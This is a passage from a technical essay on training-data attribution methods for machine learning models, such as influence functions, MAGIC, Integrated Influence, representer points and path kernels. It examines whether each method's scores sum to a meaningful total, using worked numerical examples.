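This estimate has the same form as a datamodel. Its intercept, which is the estimate for an empty dataset, is the output of the model trained on the full dataset. A group's score is the negative of the score for the rest of the dataset, so if removing 1% of the examples lowers the estimate by 0.2, removing the other 99% raises it by 0.2.

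For a model that predicts the average label, when we remove a share α of the examples, the scores predict exactly 1 − α times the real change. That is 99% of the change when we remove 1% of the data, 75% when we remove 25%, and 10% when we remove 90%. The predicted direction is always right, so groups of the same size stay in the correct order.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in experiments. For *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, they removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from logistic regression models on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, many of them from similar examples, to make the approximation as inaccurate as they could. The rank correlation between predicted and real effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted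 to lower the test loss. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, so neither the high correlation nor the underestimation is guaranteed.

Part of the motivation was to divide credit between crowdworkers who had each written some of the data. Influence scores can rank the workers, but the scores' total is near zero, so they don't give meaningful percentages.

### Correcting the size of the effect

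A Newton step predicts the effect of removing a group of examples more accurately than influence functions do, because it recalculates the Hessian without the removed examples. The step starts from the trained parameters, where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the gradient of the remaining examples is minus that of the removed ones. For a squared loss, the step is exact.

The step also behaves sensibly when all the data is removed. Without a penalty, there is no Hessian left to invert, so the method rightly gives no answer. With an L2 penalty, only the penalty remains, and the step goes exactly to the penalty's minimum at zero. In the example with λ = 1, the step gives the correct total of 2, whereas the influence scores gave 0.67.

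But every group needs a new inverse, so *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) instead takes a Newton step for each example and adds up the results. For models such as logistic regression, this means dividing each influence score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, a measure of how much it contributes to the Hessian. Both our labels have a leverage of ½, so their scores double to −1 and +1, the true leave-one-out values.

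The correction can change the total. Suppose the model predicts w × x, and the training data are a label of 0 at x = 1 and a label of 5 at x = 2. Training gives w = 2. For a test input of x = 1:

| | Label 0 | Label 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leverage | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Rescaled influence function | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Real effect of including the example | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

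The rescaled scores are right for each example, but their sum of 1.5 doesn't correspond to any single change in the data.

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data for image, email and sound classifiers. The rescaled scores closely matched the real effects, while influence functions usually underestimated them. The gap was small when there were many more examples than parameters or when the penalty was strong. Without a penalty, the leverages in least-squares regression sum to the number of parameters, so a model with half as many parameters as examples has an average leverage of ½. Ignoring leverage then causes a large error even for a single example.

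*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows how the errors grow in logistic regression with normally distributed features. For k random removals from n examples with d parameters, the typical error of the Newton step is proportional to kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, the error of influence functions is larger by a factor of about √(d/k). The analysis assumes that k and d are far below √n, which for a million examples means far fewer than 1,000 removals. A total describes the removal of the whole dataset, which is far outside this range.

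### MAGIC: an accurate straight line around the full dataset

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption that training has reached a minimum. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the final output depends only on the example weights. They then calculate the exact slope in each weight and extend it as a straight line:

estimated output = f(D) + Σ (cᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂cᵢ

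An example's weight multiplies its gradient in every update that uses it. The algorithm finds the slopes by going through the run from the last update to the first, adding up each weight's effect on the final output. Unlike TracIn scores, these slopes include each example's effects on later updates.

With plain gradient descent, raising every example's weight by 1% has the same effect as raising the step size by 1%, so the scores sum to the output's sensitivity to the step size. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and uses the label 2 and then the label 4, with a step size of 0.5. It ends at w = 2.5, and the two examples' scores are 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2. With both examples' weights set to zero, the model would stay at w = 0, so the true gap is 2.5. Linear extrapolation from the scores instead predicts w = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for the empty dataset. Adam nearly cancels out the scale of the gradients,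 so its total should be close to zero even if training is unfinished.

The estimates are very accurate near the full dataset. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and real test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. The correlation falls as the dropped share grows to 20%, because the true function curves away from the linear estimate.

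Their plots also show that the predicted losses have the right size. A random 1% of the examples accounts for 1% of the total on average, so a badly wrong total would shift all the predictions in the same direction. The plots therefore support interpreting the total as a slope at the full dataset, but they don't make the scores shares of what the model learned.

The method requires a separate calculation for every test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For this reason, Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their evaluation of language models. The three methods they tested, which need less computation, found training examples that were relevant on average, but these didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

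Mlodozeniec and colleagues also question whether fixing the random seed gives a meaningful comparison. Removing an example can shift all the later examples into different batches, and small differences can grow until training ends at a different minimum. MAGIC avoids the shift by giving the removed example a weight of zero and leaving its place in the batch empty. This precisely defines the example's effect on one run, but someone who retrains on the smaller dataset in the ordinary way will get a different run.

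### Integrated Influence: the same inputs with other labels

In Integrated Influence, no example ever leaves the dataset. Yang and colleagues keep every input and replace each true label yᵢ with a baseline label bᵢ. The labels then move back along a path, usually a straight line:

label of i at time t = (1 − t)bᵢ + t yᵢ

The model trains on the baseline labels at t = 0 and on the true labels at t = 1. Every dataset in between has n examples, so its optimum is as well defined as the original dataset's.

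The total follows from the chain rule. As t increases, all the labels move and the trained parameters move with them. The rate at which the output changes is a sum with one term per label, and each term is the speed of that label times the effect of a small change in it. Integrating one example's term from t = 0 to t = 1 gives its score, and integrating the whole sum gives

sum of scores = output after training on the true labels − output after training on the baseline labels

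Yang and colleagues use the test loss as the output, so a helpful example has a negative score.

For our two labels, the prediction is their average, and each label affects it with a slope of ½. The score is therefore half the distance that the label travels:

| Baseline labels | Baseline prediction | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | −4 | −3 | −7 |
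| 3 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With baseline labels of 0, the total is 3, the same as for Data Shapley with an empty model of w = 0. Data Shapley divides this total differently, into 0.5 and 2.5, because it includes the case where the label 4 is the only observation and moves the prediction to 4. Integrated Influence always averages the label 4 with the other label, even when the other label is set to its baseline of 0.

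Because the baseline keeps the inputs fixed, the scores measure only the effect of the labels. A hospital that contributes scans of a rare disease gets credit only for the difference between the true labels and the baseline labels, not for finding the patients. Inputs and labels are harder to separate in language models, because each word is a label at one position and part of the input at the next.

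### Influence functions as a special case

The third row of the table repeats the influence scores. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general for squared error, influence functions correspond to a single step of Integrated Influence from a baseline whose labels are the model's own predictions. Training the model on its own predictions leaves it unchanged, so the baseline output equals the final output and the total is zero. In our example, the labels along the path are 3 − t and 3 + t, which average 3 at every t.

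They consider this a bad baseline because an example that the model fits perfectly scores zero. They illustrate this with a curve fitted through several points. A training point right next to the test point gets no credit, because the curve passes through the same place with or without it.

With the labels 2, 3 and 4, the label 3 has the same problem. Its influence is zero, although it contributes 1 to the prediction of 3 when the baseline labels are 0. Zero correctly describes the effect of removing the label 3, but it is a poor account of where the prediction came from. This example supports what Leino and colleagues suspected, that influence and attribution have complementary uses. The problem is more serious for a model that fits every training label perfectly, because then every influence score is zero.

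### Choosing a baseline by unlearning the test example

Setting all the labels to a constant or shuffling them would be simple. Yang and colleagues reject both because they change the model so much that the path becomes long and the approximation less accurate. Instead, they look for a nearby model that does badly on the test example, by minimising

−(test loss) + λ × (average training loss)

This is a form of machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model. The unlearned model's predictions on the training inputs become the baseline labels, so each test example has its own baseline, and λ determines the total.

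To see how much λ matters, let the test label be 5, so that the trained model at w = 3 has a test loss of 2:

| λ | Unlearned model | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Total change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | w = 1 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −6 |
| 3 | w = 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | w = 2.5 | 0.56 | −1.69 | −1.13 |

The label 2 pulls the prediction towards 2. This helps when λ = 2, where the baseline is 1, and harms when λ = 5, where the baseline is 2.5. At λ = 1 or below, the objective has no minimum, because moving the prediction further from the test label can always lower it. In practice, Yang and colleagues update the network for only a few passes through the data, so the total also depends on how long the unlearning runs.

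The Integrated Influence paper uses two baselines for a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9. It finds helpful examples by starting from a model that considers a 4 less likely, and harmful ones by starting from a model that considers a 4 more likely, so that the test loss rises along the path. The harmful examples it found were all 9s that resembled a 4, which is sensible. But the two lists have different totals, so we can't subtract the harmful scores from the helpful ones. In the numerical example with training labels 2 and 4 and a test label of 5, a harmful-example baseline of w = 4 gives a total of +1.5, all from the label 2. The label 4 scores 0 with that baseline and −4.5 with the baseline of w = 1.

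### The sum that nobody reported

Yang and colleagues tested the scores with the LDS, the rank correlation between summed scores and the outputs of retrained models. For linear regression with 100 training examples and ten features, the results depended on the noise in the labels:

| Noise in training and test labels | Integrated Influence | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low in training, high in test | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 |
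| High in both | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| High in training, low in test | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 |

On 5,000 MNIST images, Integrated Influence had the highest correlation at 0.1635, followed by TracIn at 0.1379, TRAK at 0.1115 and influence functions at 0.1035, but all four correlations are weak. In a search for mislabelled images, where each image had its own baseline, Integrated Influence led by a small margin.

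None of these results tests completeness. The paper doesn't report how the sum of the scores compares with the change in test loss, although checking this would require only the losses of the two models at the ends of the path.

The sum is worth checking because the method replaces the integral with a few steps and evaluates the slope at the end of each one. With baseline labels of 0 and a test label of 3, the true total is −4.5, but five steps give −3.6 and a single step gives 0. The algorithm also assumes that one pass of gradient descent reaches each new optimum, and it compresses the Hessian to save memory.

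For classification, another shortcut changes the baseline. A baseline label is a list of probabilities, such as 30% for a 9 and 70% for a 4. To avoid very large gradients, Yang and colleagues keep only the probability of the true class, here the 70% for a 4. The loss for this label is 0.7 times the ordinary loss for a 4, so the example keeps its true label but has less weight. The path therefore changes the examples' weights rather than their labels. If every example started at the same weight, an unregularised model would be the same at both ends of the path, and the total would again be zero.

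## Representer methods: scores that sum to the prediction itself

The efficiency axiom in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) requires the attribution scores for a test input x to sum to f(x), the model's prediction. The axiom subtracts no baseline from the prediction, whereas Integrated Influence needs a set of baseline labels. If the model predicts 3, the scores must sum to 3, whatever an untrained model would have predicted.

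### A weight times a similarity

Tsai and colleagues combine efficiency with five other axioms. Let s(i→x) be the score of training example i for the prediction at x.

- Self-explanation: if s(i→i) = 0, then s(i→x) = 0 for every x.
- Symmetric zero: if examples i and j both have nonzero scores for themselves and s(i→j) = 0, then s(j→i) = 0.
- Symmetric cycle: around any loop of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions. For three examples, s(1→2) s(2→3) s(3→1) = s(1→3) s(3→2) s(2→1).
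- Continuity: a tiny change in the test input changes the score only slightly.
- Irreducibility: the matrix of scores that any group of training examples have for one another never has a negative determinant.

According to their theorem, a method satisfies these five axioms if and only if its scores have the form

s(i→x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

Each training example i has a weight αᵢ, which is the same for every test input. K is a kernel, a symmetric measure of similarity that turns each of two inputs into a list of features and takes the dot product of the lists.

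The proof relies mainly on the cycle axiom. If the scores have this form, s(i→j)/s(j→i) equals αᵢ/αⱼ, because K cancels. We can therefore set one example's weight to 1 and find another's by multiplying such ratios along a chain of examples that connects them. The cycle axiom guarantees that every chain gives the same answer. Dividing the scores by the weights leaves a symmetric function, and continuity and irreducibility imply that this function is a kernel.

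As written, the irreducibility axiom is too strong. For a group of one, it requires s(i→i) to be at least zero, which rules out negative weights. The theorem allows negative weights, and the methods based on it use them. The axiom can also contradict efficiency. If the only training example has a prediction of −3, efficiency requires its score for itself to be −3, which irreducibility forbids. Applying the condition to the kernel instead of the scores would solve both problems.

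Efficiency also requires that f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) for every x, so the model has to be a weighted sum of similarity functions, one for each training example. If the inputs are single numbers and K(x, x′) = x × x′, every such sum is a straight line through the origin, so no weights can reproduce f(x) = x². In such cases Tsai and colleagues use the closest function of this form, and the scores sum to that function's output instead of the model's.

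The axioms don't determine the kernel, and sometimes they don't determine the weights either. The two-observation example has no inputs, so K is 1 for every pair and any two scores that sum to w satisfy efficiency. Larger models have the same problem. One text classifier in the paper has 12,000 training examples but only 50 features in its last layer. If K compares these features, at least 11,950 independent changes to the weights leave every prediction the same.

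### Representer points

Representer point selection, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the weights from the way training ends. It treats a network as a fixed set of features Φ(x) followed by a linear last layer, so that f(x) = Φ(x) · θ. Suppose that θ minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², and let ℓᵢ′ be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the prediction. The scores follow in three steps:

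1. At the minimum the gradient is zero: (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ′ Φ(xᵢ) + λθ = 0.
2. Solving for θ gives θ = Σ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′/(nλ).
3. Taking the dot product with Φ(x) gives f(x) = Σ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ) · Φ(x).

Each term of the last sum is one example's score, so the scores add up to the prediction. Tsai and colleagues show that this decomposition is a special case of their formula, where the kernel is the dot product of last-layer features.

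For the labels 2 and 4, let the penalty be 0.25w², so λ = 0.5. The gradient of the penalised loss is (w − 3) + 0.5w, which is zero at w = 2. Since nλ = 1, each score is the label minus the prediction. The label 2 scores 0 and the label 4 scores 2, which sum to the prediction of 2. This is the same model as the Bayesian one with a prior mean of 0, whose Shapley values, 0.5 and 1.5, also sum to 2. Its influence scores, 0 and 0.67, are the representer scores divided by 3.

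The scores sum to the prediction minus an implicit baseline, which is the output at the penalty's minimum. For example, if we replace the penalty with 0.25(w − 10)², training gives w = 5.33 and the scores are −3.33 and −1.33, which sum to −4.67, or 5.33 − 10. An ordinary L2 penalty pulls the last layer towards the zero function, so the baseline is 0. That is sensible for a two-class classifier with a single raw score, where 0 represents even odds. For a model that predicts temperatures, however, a baseline of 0 is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

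The strength of the penalty changes the individual scores far more than their sum:

| λ | Prediction = total | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | −3.64 | 6.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | −48.5 | 51.5 |

As λ approaches zero, the total approaches 3 while the scores grow without limit. Completeness holds in every row, but a score of 51.5 is hard to interpret as a share of 2.97.

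### Fitting a copy of the network

The derivation works only if the last layer has reached the minimum of a penalised loss. For other networks, Tsai and colleagues fit a penalised kernel model to the network's outputs and calculate the weights from that model. The scores then sum to the kernel model's prediction.

The copy learns from the network's outputs rather than the true labels, so its weights may not distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Suppose we train the original model without a penalty on the observations labeled 2 and 4, so that it predicts 3 for both. A copy with λ = 0.5 predicts 2, and each observation has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1. The weights are equal even though removing the observation labeled 2 raises the original prediction and removing the one labeled 4 lowers it.

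The target derivative is a shortcut that avoids fitting a copy. It uses the negated slope of the original model's loss on the true label, which gives the labels scores of −1 and +1. These are the same as the leave-one-out scores, but they sum to 0 instead of 3.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters, in every layer. With this kernel, target-derivative scores sum to zero at any minimum of an unpenalised training loss, because the training gradients cancel, as they do for influence functions.

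The scores from a copy based on the NTK don't sum to the original total either. Tsai and colleagues add the constant f(x) − θ · ∇f(x) to the copy, where θ now stands for all the trained parameters, because a network is generally not linear in its parameters. TRAK leaves out the same constant. The scores sum to the copy's output minus this constant. For a model that predicts a × b, θ · ∇f is 2ab, so the scores of a copy that matched the model perfectly would sum to twice the prediction.

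### How the axioms avoid the impossibility proof

The efficiency axiom has no baseline, so the proof by Taimeskhanov and Garreau seems to rule it out for any method that gives a score of zero to examples with no effect. The axioms of Tsai and colleagues don't require those zeros. If a learning algorithm always predicts 5, for example, they allow each of two training examples to score 2.5. The self-explanation and symmetric zero axioms don't constrain these scores because they apply only when a score is zero. The scores are all equal, so the products around any loop match, and the determinants are nonnegative (2.5 for one example and 0 for both).

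The contradiction disappears because self-explanation only relates scores to other scores. Tsai and colleagues compare it to the Shapley value's rule that a player who never affects the payoff gets nothing. But that rule depends on the payoff without that player, and none of their axioms involves retraining. The dataset in their setup is "potentially, though not necessarily used to train f", so their scores can describe a way to build f out of examples that were never used to train it.

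Representer points have a closer connection to training. If an example's weight is zero, its loss has no slope at the current prediction, so removing it leaves the last layer at its minimum, provided the penalty stays equally strong relative to the other losses. With no data, only the penalty remains and the last layer outputs 0, so the attributions should sum to f(x). This argument applies only to the last layer, because the features Φ come from training on the same examples and would be different if the network were retrained without some of them.

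### The initial output comes back

Tsai and colleagues also propose tracking the weights during gradient descent. Each update adds −ηℓᵢ′/b to the weight of every example in its minibatch, where η is the step size and b is the number of examples in the minibatch. After T updates the kernel model is

f_T(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + f₀(x)

where f₀ is the model before the first update. Their "tracking representers" keep the weights and leave out f₀(x), so the scores sum to the change in the prediction.

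For the two labels, one update on both with a step size of 1 moves w to 3 from any starting value:

| Initial output | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Sum | Sum + initial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | −4 | −3 | −7 | 3 |

These are also the Integrated Influence scores when both baseline labels are 0, 3 or 10, but only baseline labels of 0 satisfy the efficiency axiom.

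Each further update leaves w at 3 but adds −0.5 to the first score and 0.5 to the second. After 100 updates from w = 0, the scores are −48.5 and 51.5, which match those for a penalty of λ = 0.01 to one decimal place. Tsai and colleagues point to the general result behind this, that stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to adding a penalty.

Their experiments take another shortcut by tracking the original network's losses and multiplying the final weights by a single fixed kernel. Because a network's gradients change during training, even the formula with f₀(x) then fails. Suppose a model predicts a × b, both parameters start at 1, the only training label is 3 and the steps are tiny. The prediction rises from 1 to 3. The tracked weight is ½ ln 3 = 0.549 and the final NTK is a² + b² = 6, so the example's score is 3.30. This matches neither the final prediction of 3 nor the increase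 of 2.

### Path kernels

To get the right sum, we have to multiply each moment's loss slope by the kernel at that moment. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived the formula for infinitely small steps:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) K_t(xᵢ, x) dt

This is the gradient version of TracIn with the prediction in place of the test loss. By the chain rule, each training example contributes its own term to the prediction's rate of change.

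The formula's constant term is the initial model's output. Domingos describes the final model as the sum of this "prior model" and the model learned by gradient descent. If training includes a penalty, he adds its effect to the constant term too, so that term can change during training.

Several papers dispute Domingos's conclusion that such a model is a kernel machine. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the standard definition, in which the constant term and the weights don't depend on the test input. In Domingos's formula both do, as he acknowledges. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) traces the weights' dependence on the test input to a step that multiplies and divides by the path kernel, the integral of K_t over the training run. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the resulting weights hard to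 interpret and stop before that step. They argue that the prediction's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

These objections are more about the name than the sum, which the chain rule guarantees. Finite steps affect the sum, though, and Courtois and colleagues derive a version of the formula for them with an error that scales with the sum of the squared step sizes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to minibatches, momentum and Adam, but only for the expected prediction and with an error proportional to the step size.

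*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* removes the error by averaging test gradients. On MNIST, one gradient evaluation per step was too inaccurate, so the experiment used 200 to match the network's predictions. The initial output is still the constant term. The researchers made it the same for every input by setting the last layer's parameters to zero before training. Each of the ten classes then starts with a log-probability of −ln 10 = −2.30. If the correct class ends at −0.01, the scores for that output sum to 2.29. If the outputs were the raw class scores instead, the initial value would be 0, and the path formula would satisfy the efficiency axiom exactly.

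A penalty can also shrink the contribution of the initial output. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) derives a constant term of e^(−λT) f₀(x) for training with an L2 penalty of strength λ on the last layer, where T is the training time. With λ = 1 and T = 5, only 0.7% of the initial output remains. The formula also discounts each update's contribution by the amount the penalty later shrinks it.

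This discounting connects path kernels to representer points. In the penalised model of our two labels, training settles at w = 2 and the discounted scores settle at 0 and 2, which are the representer scores. In Domingos's version, the score for label 4 would keep rising by 2 per unit of time after the model stopped changing, while the constant term fell by 2, so the total would still equal the same prediction.

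### The deletion experiments

Tsai and colleagues compared the weights by retraining small image classifiers without the examples that had the most negative scores. Removing examples that lower a prediction should raise it. They removed up to 10% of the training set in steps of 2% and averaged the change in the prediction score. The tasks were to distinguish the digits 1 and 5 in MNIST, and aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. Each result covers 50 networks with different random initialisations and ten test images per network. All three kinds of weight used the NTK of the trained network:

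| Weights | Sum of the scores | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted copy | copy's output minus a constant | 1.88 | 2.27 |
| Target derivative | zero at a minimum of the unpenalised loss | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Tracking | no fixed total | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Random removal | | −0.50 | 0.14 |

The weights that reproduce the fitted kernel model did worst, and the best-performing weights have no clear total. The original representer points allow a cleaner comparison, because with last-layer features their scores sum to the copy's prediction without an extra constant. Replacing their weights with tracked ones raised the result from 2.51 to 3.44 on MNIST, from 1.65 to 2.26 on CIFAR-10, from 0.37 to 1.34 on toxic comments, and from 0.86 to 2.14 on news articles.

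So satisfying the efficiency axiom doesn't make scores good at finding harmful examples. But these results don't show that completeness makes scores worse, because the methods also differ in how they use the labels. If a training image has the wrong label and the network still classifies it correctly, the copy uses only the correct prediction, so it can count the image as support for the correct class even though the label pushed the network away from that class. The target derivative and tracking both use the label from the training data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that tracking also succeeds because the loss flattens out by the end of training and its gradients become less informative.

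The experiment also uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can't test their total. Comparing the sum of the deleted examples' scores with the measured change in the prediction would test their size, but even exact representer scores can fail that test. In the penalised two-label model, the label 4 scores 2, the entire prediction. If we remove it and keep the penalty equally strong relative to the remaining loss, the prediction falls only from 2 to 1, because the label 2 now raises it from 0 to 1.
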